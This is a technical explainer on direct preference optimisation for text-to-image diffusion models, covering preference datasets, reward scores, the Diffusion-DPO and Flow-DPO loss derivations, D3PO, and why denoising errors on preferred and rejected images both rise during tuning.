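# Direct preference optimisation for text-to-image diffusion models, and whether steering at sampling time adds to it

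## Diffusion models, preference data and the scores used to judge images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a generative model using pairs of outputs for the same request, with a record of which one people preferred. Training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. Rafailov and colleagues devised DPO for language models in 2023, and later that year Wallace and colleagues adapted it to text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, as Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO changes the generator's weights once, and every later image comes from the changed model.

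A second group of methods, called steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while an image is being generated. These methods use a network that scores images to push each new image towards a higher score. The simplest, best-of-N, generates N images and keeps the one with the highest score. Steering adds some computation for every image, while tuning requires a lot of computation once. A developer can do both, so the practical question is whether steering still helps after tuning, and how much.

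### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training takes a real image x₀ with its caption c and mixes in random noise. At noise level t the mixture is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and aₜ sets how much of the original survives. It falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. A neural network, the denoiser, receives xₜ, t and c and outputs a guess ε̂(xₜ, t, c) at the noise. Training minimises the squared error

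‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, note that this amounts to learning the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Nothing in the loss asks whether anyone likes the image. The denoiser imitates its training images, good and bad alike.

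To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats a cycle. The denoiser predicts the noise in xₜ. The sampler subtracts this prediction and rescales the result to estimate the finished image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ, which is blurry early on and sharp near the end. It then forms the next, slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁ as a weighted average of x̂₀ and xₜ, usually with a little fresh noise added. A run may take 100 such steps. The estimate x̂₀ matters for steering because a scoring network can score it before the image is complete.

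Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation. Flow-matching models such as FLUX mix image and noise along a straight line. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction from image to noise, whereas older models predict the noise itself. The cycle is otherwise much the same.

Most text-to-image models also rely on classifier-free guidance (CFG). Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), trained a single network both with the condition and without it, feeding in an empty token ∅ for the second case. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions and the sampler combines them:

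ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

With w = 1, classifier-free guidance (CFG) gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger w extrapolates past that prediction, away from what the network would draw without a prompt. The sampler then draws approximately from p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ, which gives the match with the prompt more weight than Bayes' rule would. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted CFG. An "unsteered" model in an experiment therefore nearly always has CFG switched on, and a fair comparison holds w fixed.

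### Preference pairs and where they come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two images made for it, and a person's choice between them. The chosen image is called the winner and the other the loser.

Most Diffusion-DPO work trains on Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) collected the data through a web application, recruiting users through social media. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The first version has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. Kirstain and colleagues report more than a million examples in the second version, Pick-a-Pic v2, while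 Jiang and colleagues, who train on it, report about 900,000 pairs from 58,000 prompts. Ties probably account for the difference, since a tie has no winner for DPO to learn from. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most pairs in the first version, which is possible because the data include anonymous user identifiers.

The collection has quirks that a tuned model may inherit. The application varied the guidance scale w, and users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3. Their choices therefore partly reflect a taste for stronger guidance, and a model that learns from them may partly learn to imitate a higher CFG setting. If so, the effects of tuning and of sampling changes overlap. Prompts also repeat. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic entries use a prompt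 that occurs more than 50 times.

Wu and colleagues built their own dataset, HPD v2, with 57 paid contractors. It has 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images from nine generators and a set of real photographs. One annotator ranked each group of four images in the training set, giving six pairs per group, while ten annotators ranked each group in the test set. Many prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public log of prompts from Stable Diffusion users. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, so Wu and colleagues first used ChatGPT to remove style words.

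*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) released HPDv3, which extends this to 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It adds high-quality photographs, images from newer generators such as FLUX, and choices that Midjourney users made on Discord. Between nine and nineteen annotators judged each pair outside the Midjourney portion.

People disagree about images often enough to limit what any method can learn. In HPD v2, annotators agreed 93% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 with a reward model and found that the two images in most pairs had similar scores. Such images often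 differ only in style, and another person might well have chosen the other one.

### From pairs to a score

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each image x has a hidden reward r(c, x) for the prompt c, and that the chance of a person choosing xʷ over xˡ depends only on the difference:

P(xʷ beats xˡ) = σ(r(c, xʷ) − r(c, xˡ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

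If two images have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an image's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to the reward of every image for a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

A reward model is a network that learns r from pairs by minimising −log σ(r(c, xʷ) − r(c, xˡ)). Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, most strongly for pairs that the network currently ranks wrongly. DPO starts from the same loss but writes the reward in terms of the generator's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

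A handful of scores recur in nearly every experiment.

- **CLIPScore** measures how well an image fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between the two in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. No preference data went into it.
- **The LAION aesthetic predictor** is a linear layer on top of CLIP's image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images. It never sees the prompt.
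- **ImageReward** comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, who fine-tuned BLIP, another image-and-text network, on 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators over 8,878 prompts from DiffusionDB.
- **PickScore** is a large CLIP model that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on the first version of Pick-a-Pic.
- **HPSv2** is a CLIP model of the same size, fine-tuned on HPD v2. Its successor **HPSv3** builds on Qwen2-VL, a newer vision-language model, learns from HPDv3, and outputs a spread as well as a mean, to allow for unreliable labels.
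- **GenEval** works differently. It runs an object detector on the image and checks whether the requested objects are there, in the right number, colour and position. Its detector learned from labelled photographs, and no one's taste enters into it.

These scores are mediocre judges of single pairs. Ma and colleagues measured how often each one agrees with the human choice on the HPDv3 test set. The rates were 76.9% for HPSv3 (which was trained on HPDv3 data), about 65% for PickScore and HPSv2, 58.6% for ImageReward, and 48.6% for CLIP (slightly below chance). The scores are much better at ranking whole generators. The rank correlation with human rankings was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward, though only 0.30 for CLIP. Averaging over many images cancels random errors, but it does not help once a method searches for high-scoring images, because the search picks out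 images that the scorer overrates.

The scores also use very different scales. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion XL before and after Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts. PickScore rises from 0.2203 to 0.2256, ImageReward rises from 0.51 to 0.76, and the aesthetic score stays at 5.99. A reader can't tell from the raw figures which of these changes a viewer would notice. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on win rates, the share of cases in which the tuned model's image outscores the base model's.

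### From reward-based training to DPO, and the models under test

Reward models were first used as training targets. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, May 2023) presented DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only when the image is finished. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, May 2023) trained Stable Diffusion on ImageReward in a similar way, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) to keep it from overfitting to the reward. Both methods must generate new images throughout training. Diffusion-DPO, introduced in November 2023, instead learns from a fixed set of pairs. By 2024 the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 had applied it to their large base models (Liu, Shao and colleagues, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024). Reinforcement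 learning has since returned in newer forms such as GRPO, which scores each image relative to others generated for the same prompt.

Most published comparisons use two older models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), which dates from 2022 and has under a billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which followed in 2023 with 2.6 billion. Jiang and colleagues still tested on both in 2026, though they are well behind the best generators of late 2026. Some newer experiments use flow-matching models, either Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5 (SD3, SD3.5) or the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages −0.24, SDXL 8.20 and FLUX.1-dev 10.43. A weak base model has more room to improve than a strong one, so a large gain on SD 1.5 is poor evidence of a large gain on a current model.

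### What it means for the gains to stack

Suppose tuning and steering each raise a score over the base model when used alone. Full addition means that using both raises the score by about the sum of the two gains. Partial addition means that the combination beats either method alone but gains less than the sum. No addition means that it only matches the better method, and harm means that it scores below the better method.

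Distinguishing these four outcomes requires measuring four models on the same prompts: the base model, the tuned model, the steered base model and the steered tuned model. Many papers report only that steering improved a tuned model, which is compatible with all four outcomes, including harm, because the steered base model might have scored higher still.

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, published enough numbers to fill in all four arms for SDXL. They steered with ImageReward, running four samples in parallel and copying the promising ones during sampling.

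| SDXL | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.557 | 0.871 |
| Tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 0.581 | 0.859 |
| Base, steered | 0.649 | 1.298 |
| Tuned, steered | 0.676 | 1.198 |

On GenEval, tuning adds 0.024 and steering adds 0.092; together they add 0.118, about the sum of the two gains. On ImageReward, the steered tuned model scores 0.10 below the steered base model, so tuning hurts when combined with steering. Singhal and colleagues correctly observed that steering improved the tuned model on every metric, but the drop appears only in comparison with the steered base model. The table gives no error bars, and the two scores used different prompts, so neither result should carry much weight alone. Singhal and colleagues also report that ImageReward has a maximum of about 2, which leaves less room for a second gain to show.

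Steering favours images that its reward model scores highly, so that model's score would rise even if people saw no difference. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, call the general problem reward hacking, in which a generator optimised hard against an imperfect proxy comes to exploit the proxy's quirks. A test of whether steering adds to preference tuning therefore needs a held-out score, one used in neither the tuning nor the steering.

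Few scores are fully held out. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset also used to train most Diffusion-DPO models, so it favours the tuned models. PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP and may share its weaknesses. GenEval is more independent, but an ugly image can pass it if it shows the right number of objects in the right colours.

The choice of prompts can also change the result. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's ImageReward score by 0.25 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts above, but lowered it slightly on the prompts that Singhal and colleagues used. A four-arm comparison therefore cannot combine arms from different papers.

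## How the Diffusion-DPO loss is derived

DPO replaces a reward model with the generator's own probabilities, using algebra that is exact and works for any generator. Applying it to a diffusion model requires several approximations, because nobody can compute the probability the model assigns to a finished image. Later papers restate the derivation by Wallace and colleagues, and *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest versions.

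### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose that every image x for a prompt c has a known reward r(c, x). Tuning should raise the average reward while keeping the generator close to the base model, which already knows how to draw. The usual objective is to find the distribution p that maximises

E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here E is the average over images drawn from p, and p_ref is the base model's distribution. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) over the same images, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

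This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

p\*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

The normaliser Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the objective in terms of p\* gives β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p\*. So p\*, also called the tilted distribution, maximises the objective.

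If the base model generates two images equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the optimum with β = 1 generates the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 10 the ratio is only 1.1, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A smaller β therefore allows a larger change from the base model. No value of β lets the optimum generate an image that the base model could never generate.

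Z(c) is a sum over every possible image, so p\* can't be computed directly. DPO avoids the problem by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(c, x) = β log(p\*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) + β log Z(c)

Any tuned model p_θ is then the optimum for some reward. That reward is the model's implicit reward, β log(p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)), plus a term β log Z(c) that is the same for every image with the same prompt. The implicit reward is positive for images that tuning made more probable and negative for images it made less probable.

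The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both images in a pair share a prompt, so β log Z(c) cancels. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ( β log(p_θ(xʷ|c) / p_ref(xʷ|c)) − β log(p_θ(xˡ|c) / p_ref(xˡ|c)) )

This is the reward-model loss from the previous section with the implicit reward in place of r. Minimising it trains the generator and its implicit reward together.

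The logarithm comes from using KL divergence as the penalty. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation for a family of divergences. If u is the ratio p_θ / p_ref, the KL penalty gives an implicit reward of β log u, which can grow without limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives β log(2u / (1 + u)), which never exceeds β log 2. In tests on SD 1.5, Sun and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon version gave the best balance between preference scores and variety, but nearly all other work keeps KL.

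### From images to denoising steps

A language model writes a text one token at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the text. A diffusion model has no such shortcut. Many different sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the sum over all of them:

p_θ(x₀|c) = sum over all paths of p(x_T) · p_θ(x_T₋₁|x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x₀|x₁, c)

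The probability of each denoising path is easy to compute because every step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, but *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that summing over all the paths is hard.

Diffusion-DPO therefore works with whole paths, or trajectories. It defines a reward for the complete path from noise to image and penalises the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. The algebra above goes through unchanged, with path probabilities in place of image probabilities. The tuned and base models start from the same Gaussian noise, so the starting point drops out of their ratio. What remains is a sum over steps:

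log-ratio of a path = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T, where sₜ = log( p_θ(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) )

Computing all T terms for every pair would be slow and would use a lot of memory. The sum equals T times the average of sₜ over a randomly chosen step, but that average sits inside −log σ. Jiang and colleagues describe how Jensen's inequality gets it out. Because −log σ is a convex function, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The original loss is therefore at most the average over t of

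−log σ( βT · (sₜʷ − sₜˡ) )

Training minimises this upper bound, which needs only one random step per pair.

The remaining obstacle is that xₜ and xₜ₋₁ should lie on a path the tuned model would have taken to this particular image, and finding such a path requires inverting the denoising process. Diffusion-DPO instead takes both states from the forward process, the ordinary noising used in training.

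Both models use the same variance at each step, so after this replacement the log-ratio depends only on how far each model's predicted mean lies from the target. That mean is a linear function of the predicted noise. Averaged over xₜ₋₁, the log-ratio sₜ therefore becomes the base model's squared error in predicting the noise minus the tuned model's, with the difference multiplied by a weight ω that depends on t.

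### The loss and its four errors

The final loss for one pair, as Li, Li and colleagues write it, is

−log σ( −βTω · [ (‖εʷ − ε̂_θ(xₜʷ)‖² − ‖εʷ − ε̂_ref(xₜʷ)‖²) − (‖εˡ − ε̂_θ(xₜˡ)‖² − ‖εˡ − ε̂_ref(xₜˡ)‖²) ] )

averaged over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise. Both denoisers also receive t and c, which the formula leaves out. The four squared errors are, in order:

- The tuned model's error on the noised winner. Training pushes this down.
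- The base model's error on the same noised winner. It is a fixed baseline, which corrects for the fact that some images are harder to denoise than others.
- The tuned model's error on the noised loser. Training pushes this up.
- The base model's error on the noised loser, again a fixed baseline.

Each update takes four passes through a denoiser, and only the two through the tuned model need gradients.

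Yang, Kim and colleagues give a shorter derivation of the same loss. They replace the probability of an image with the probability of recovering it from a noisy copy in a single step, p_θ(x₀|xₜ, c), and treat that as a Gaussian centred on the estimate x̂₀. Their version makes the implicit reward easy to interpret. An image has a high implicit reward if the tuned model restores it from noise better than the base model does. Anyone with both sets of weights can estimate this reward for any image by averaging over several noise levels.

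### One update in numbers

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the factor in front of the bracket as β/2, which absorbs T and ω. The example below uses β = 3000, so the factor is 1500, and invented errors averaged over the entries of the noise array.

| | Tuned model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1196 | 0.1200 | −0.0004 |
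| Loser | 0.1502 | 0.1500 | +0.0002 |

The term in brackets is −0.0004 − 0.0002 = −0.0006. Multiplying it by −1500 gives a margin of 0.9, and σ(0.9) = 0.71, so the tuned model's implicit reward predicts a 71% chance that a person prefers the winner. The loss is −log 0.71 = 0.34.

The size of the update depends on how far this predicted probability is below 1. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) gives the gradient of the DPO loss as proportional to β(1 − σ(βz)), where βz is the margin. Here β is 1500 and 1 − σ(βz) is about 0.29, which gives a weight of 434. The update lowers the tuned model's error on the winner and raises its error on the loser, both with this weight.

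At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 750. A pair that the tuned model ranked wrongly, with a margin of −0.9, would get a weight of 1066. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, including any that are mislabelled.

You can't tell from the margin whether the tuned model got better at denoising the winner. If its error had risen by 0.0004 on the winner and 0.0010 on the loser, the bracket would still be −0.0006, and the loss and weight would be the same. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that both errors do tend to rise during training.

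### Why beta is in the thousands

Jiang and colleagues set β to 3000 for SD 1.5 and 5000 for SDXL, following Wallace and colleagues. DPO for language models typically uses values around 0.1, mostly because the units are different.

The quoted β already includes the number of steps T, which is 1000 in Stable Diffusion's training schedule. Training code also usually averages the squared error over the entries of the compressed image, whereas the formula sums it. For SD 1.5, the compressed image has 16,384 entries at the standard 512 × 512 pixels, so multiplying the average by 1500 is the same as multiplying the sum by about 0.09. For SDXL, which has 65,536 entries at its standard size, multiplying the average by 2500 is the same as multiplying the sum by about 0.04.

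The example shows why the factor has to be large. Tuning changes the average error only in the third or fourth decimal place. With β = 1, the margin would be 0.0003 and the sigmoid would stay at almost exactly one half, so every pair would keep nearly its full weight however far the model had moved. With β = 3000, a change of 0.0006 cuts the weight by 42%. With β = 300, the same cut would take a change ten times as large, so a smaller β lets the tuned model move further.

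Even so, β doesn't determine how far a model ends up from its base. Jiang and colleagues used the same β as Wallace and colleagues, but with an effective learning rate about 21 times lower (9.6 × 10⁻⁷ against 2.048 × 10⁻⁵). Two models with the same β may therefore have been tuned by very different amounts.

### What the approximations may cost

The step from rewards to the DPO loss is exact if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The later steps are approximate, and training on real data adds another source of error.

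- *One vote per pair.* The loss for a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows and has no minimum. Opposing votes on the same pair would stop this, but most training pairs have only one vote. The KL penalty is then weaker than the objective suggests, and the learning rate and the length of training do much of the work of keeping the model near its base.
- *Paths in place of images.* The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. The penalty can therefore rise when the model takes a different route to the same pictures, which may hold it back more than necessary.
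- *Jensen's inequality.* The bound is loose when margins differ between steps. Suppose a path has two steps with margins of +2 and −2, where the true loss depends on their average. The average is 0, for a loss of 0.69, but averaging the two separate losses gives 1.13. Training on the bound favours a model that prefers the winner at every noise level, even though people judged only the finished image.
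- *Noising in place of denoising.* The replacement is accurate if noised images resemble the states that the model passes through when it generates. This roughly holds for a well-trained base model on images like its own. It becomes less accurate as tuning moves the model away, and it was never very accurate for SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, whose images come from other generators.
- *A constant weight.* The exact ω varies with the noise level, but most implementations set it to a constant. Yang, Kim and colleagues make the same simplification when they treat a ratio that depends on t as roughly 1. This changes how much training attends to high noise levels, which settle the layout of an image, relative to low ones, which settle its details.

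Using one random timestep and one draw of noise per pair adds variance to the updates but no bias beyond that of the bound. Fu and colleagues add the same noise to the winner and the loser, so some of this variance cancels in the difference between them.

Little direct evidence shows which of these matters most. Li, Li and colleagues blame the noising step. They replace it with paths recovered by running a deterministic sampler backwards, and report that training converges more than twice as fast. But their method also reduces the four errors to two, so the speed-up may not come from the more accurate paths.

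### The flow-matching version

In flow-matching models, the straight-line mixture is xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the velocity is v = ε − x₀. Given xₜ, a velocity determines the noise through ε = xₜ + (1 − t) · v, so an error in one is a scaled error in the other:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = (1 − t)² · ‖v − v̂‖²

Liu, Liu and colleagues substitute this into the Diffusion-DPO loss to get Flow-DPO. It has the same four terms, but with velocity errors instead of noise errors and βₜ = β(1 − t)² instead of β.

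They then found that a constant β works better. They tuned a video generator on pairs labelled by their own reward model, VideoReward, and used the same model to compare the tuned generator with the untuned one. They also checked the results on VBench, a separate video benchmark.

| | Visual quality, win rate | Motion quality, win rate | Match with the prompt, win rate | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
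| Untuned | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

The win rates are for prompts from VideoGen-Eval. The first version did better on looks and motion but much worse on following the prompt, and its VBench total fell by more than two points. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suspect it also explains why an earlier attempt by other researchers to apply DPO to flow matching left the model worse than before tuning.

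Their explanation is that βₜ falls to zero at high noise levels, which removes the penalty there and lets the model overfit. This can't fully explain the result, because the same factor also shrinks the gradient at those levels. They also suggest that uneven weights make training harder for a network that handles all noise levels at once. There is no particular reason to consider the factor (1 − t)² correct, because it comes from a loss that had already replaced the exact weights with a constant.

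The evidence for a constant β comes from one video model, and image models may behave differently. *ColorFLUX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the flow-matching loss to the image model FLUX.1 to restore colour to old photographs, but cites the video result without retesting it. Its preference pairs need no annotators, because the winner is a real colour photograph and the loser is the same photograph with its brightness, contrast or saturation altered to imitate fading.

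### D3PO: denoising as a series of decisions

D3PO, a second adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, appeared in the same month as Diffusion-DPO, in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023). Like the earlier reinforcement-learning methods DDPO and DPOK, D3PO treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is choosing the next, slightly cleaner image.

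D3PO replaces the reward with Q, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. Maximising Q with a KL penalty at each step leads, by the same algebra as before, to a loss on single steps:

−log σ( β log(p_θ(xₜ₋₁ʷ|xₜʷ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁ʷ|xₜʷ, c)) − β log(p_θ(xₜ₋₁ˡ|xₜˡ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁ˡ|xₜˡ, c)) )

Apart from the factor T, this is the Diffusion-DPO loss after Jensen's inequality is applied but before noising replaces denoising. D3PO doesn't need that replacement, because the model being tuned has just generated both images and the program has stored every step, but each round of training needs new images and new judgements. Training on single steps saves memory. Yang, Tao and colleagues estimate that training on a whole path at once would take more than 100 GB.

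People see only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every step towards the winner was better than the matching step towards the loser, much as a game-playing program might credit every move in a game it won.

The derivation also leaves out the normaliser. In ordinary DPO the normaliser cancels because both images share a prompt. In D3PO it depends on the state, and the two images share a state only at the first step, where both start from the same noise. After that, the normalisers differ by an amount that reflects how promising each half-finished image already was. The loss omits this difference, so a later step can get credit for an advantage that an earlier step created.

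D3PO still worked in practice. Yang, Tao and colleagues used it to tune Stable Diffusion to match prompts better. They ran ten rounds with β = 0.1 and 20 denoising steps, collecting judgements on 4,000 new image pairs in each round. Raters then compared images from four models on 300 prompts and preferred D3PO's 55.7% of the time. A model trained with reward-weighted examples got 18.7%, the base model 14.7%, and a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images 11%. The tuned model from each round became the reference for the next, so the KL penalty limited the change within a round but not the total distance from the original model.

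## What preference tuning changes in the model

Researchers have measured the images from tuned models far more thoroughly than the networks themselves. The denoising errors in the DPO loss link a network to its images. These errors are easy to track during training, but they don't change as the loss would suggest.

### Both errors rise

Fu and colleagues tracked the denoising error on preferred and rejected images while tuning SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps. The gap between the two errors widened, as intended, but both errors rose, with the error on rejected images rising faster. The tuned model ranked the pairs more confidently but was worse than the base model at restoring either image from noise.

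The explanation lies in the inner product of two gradients. Let Lʷ be half the tuned model's squared error on the noised winner, minus the same quantity for the base model, and let Lˡ be the equivalent for the loser. Their gradients with respect to the weights are gʷ and gˡ. Apart from a positive factor that scales both gradients equally, a DPO step of size η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (gʷ − gˡ)

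For a small step, each error changes by the inner product of its gradient with Δθ:

ΔLʷ ≈ −η (‖gʷ‖² − gʷ·gˡ)

ΔLˡ ≈ η (‖gˡ‖² − gʷ·gˡ)

Subtracting the loser's change in error from the winner's gives ΔLʷ − ΔLˡ ≈ −η ‖gʷ − gˡ‖², which is never positive, so a small step on a pair never narrows that pair's margin. But the winner's error falls only if gʷ·gˡ is smaller than ‖gʷ‖².

This condition can easily fail. The winner and the loser share a prompt, a noise level and a network, so a change to the network that worsens the denoising of one will often worsen the other, and their gradients then point in similar directions. If the loser's gradient is also much longer, the inner product exceeds ‖gʷ‖². This probably becomes more likely as training continues, because every update increases the loser's error, and the gradient of a squared error grows with the error.

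Suppose gʷ has length 1, gˡ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The winner's error rises by 0.6η and the loser's by 2.4η, so the margin improves by 1.8η even though both errors increase.

Language models behave similarly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when DPO tunes Pythia-410M, a small language model, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can both fall while the gap between them grows. Probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability must go to other outputs, which don't appear in the loss and may be good. In the SD 1.5 runs of Fu and colleagues, PickScore and HPSv2 rose early in training and only later levelled off or fell. A rising error on the winner is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the images have got worse.

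### Limiting the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's gradient by a factor λ before each step. The change in the winner's error becomes

ΔLʷ ≈ −η (‖gʷ‖² − λ gʷ·gˡ)

If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive λ is safe. Otherwise the winner's error doesn't rise as long as

λ ≤ ‖gʷ‖² / (gʷ·gˡ)

In the example above, the limit is 1/1.6, or 0.625. At that value the winner's error does not change and the loser's rises by 0.9η, so the margin still widens, but at half the earlier rate.

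Computing this ratio exactly requires separate gradients for every weight in the network. Fu and colleagues use a shortcut based on the denoiser's output, where the gradient is simply the error vector e = ε̂ − ε:

λ_safe = (1 − μ) · ‖eʷ‖² / (eʷ·eˡ)

They clip the result to between 0 and 1, and set it to 1 if eʷ·eˡ is not positive. The shortcut ignores how the outputs depend on the weights, and the slack μ leaves a margin for this omission. So the guarantee that the winner's error won't rise is only approximate in practice, even for small steps. The shortcut added about a second to a training step of 183 seconds, whereas the exact ratio took 314 seconds and gave almost the same scores.

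The table gives results on the HPSv2 prompts. It also includes a model that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on only the preferred images, using the ordinary diffusion loss.

| | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
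| Diffusion-DPO with λ_safe | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On SD 1.5 the safeguard does about as well as ignoring the losers. This is less surprising given that μ was set to 0.9, so the method used only a tenth of the loser gradient that the output-space formula would have allowed. A fixed λ gave roughly two thirds of the improvement over plain DPO, so much of the benefit comes from giving the loser less weight.

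SDXL differs in that training on the winning images alone made it worse, probably because many of the winners in Pick-a-Pic came from weaker generators. Contrasting winners with losers still helps SDXL, but the safeguard adds little to its ImageReward score.

The largest effect was on FLUX.1-dev, which Fu and colleagues tuned on 186,000 pairs of their own. Plain Diffusion-DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced GenEval from 0.66 to 0.23 and ImageReward from 0.99 to −0.78. At a rate 100 times lower, it barely changed either score. With the safeguard and the higher rate, GenEval rose to 0.71 and ImageReward to 1.11.

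Fu and colleagues report no results for learning rates between those two, so plain DPO might have worked at an intermediate one. It has worked on other large flow-matching models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, reports that DPO improved models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, as judged in a human preference study.

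### Collapse with perfect labels

Noisy votes could explain some of this damage. Jiang and colleagues removed that possibility in a toy experiment. Their "images" are points in a plane, grouped in eight well-separated Gaussian clusters around a ring, with good and bad clusters alternating. They trained a small diffusion model on all eight, then tuned it with Diffusion-DPO on pairs in which the winner always came from a good cluster and the loser from a bad one.

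All good points have the same reward here, so the correct tilted distribution keeps the four good clusters equally common and makes the four bad ones rarer. At β = 0.5, 1 and 3, the tuned model drifted away from this target. Its samples became unevenly spread and, with longer training, collapsed to varying degrees. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model only on the good points, which was stable and covered all four good clusters.

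Jiang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of winners and losers and concluded that both fell under a large β. That would match the rising errors in SD 1.5, but their account contradicts itself. They define each loss as a negative log-probability and write that both losses decreased, which would mean that both probabilities rose. The samples clearly show the collapse, but this explanation of it is less certain.

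The toy example may also exaggerate the problem because none of its votes go against a good cluster. Real preference data contain enough disagreement to keep the margins slightly smaller.

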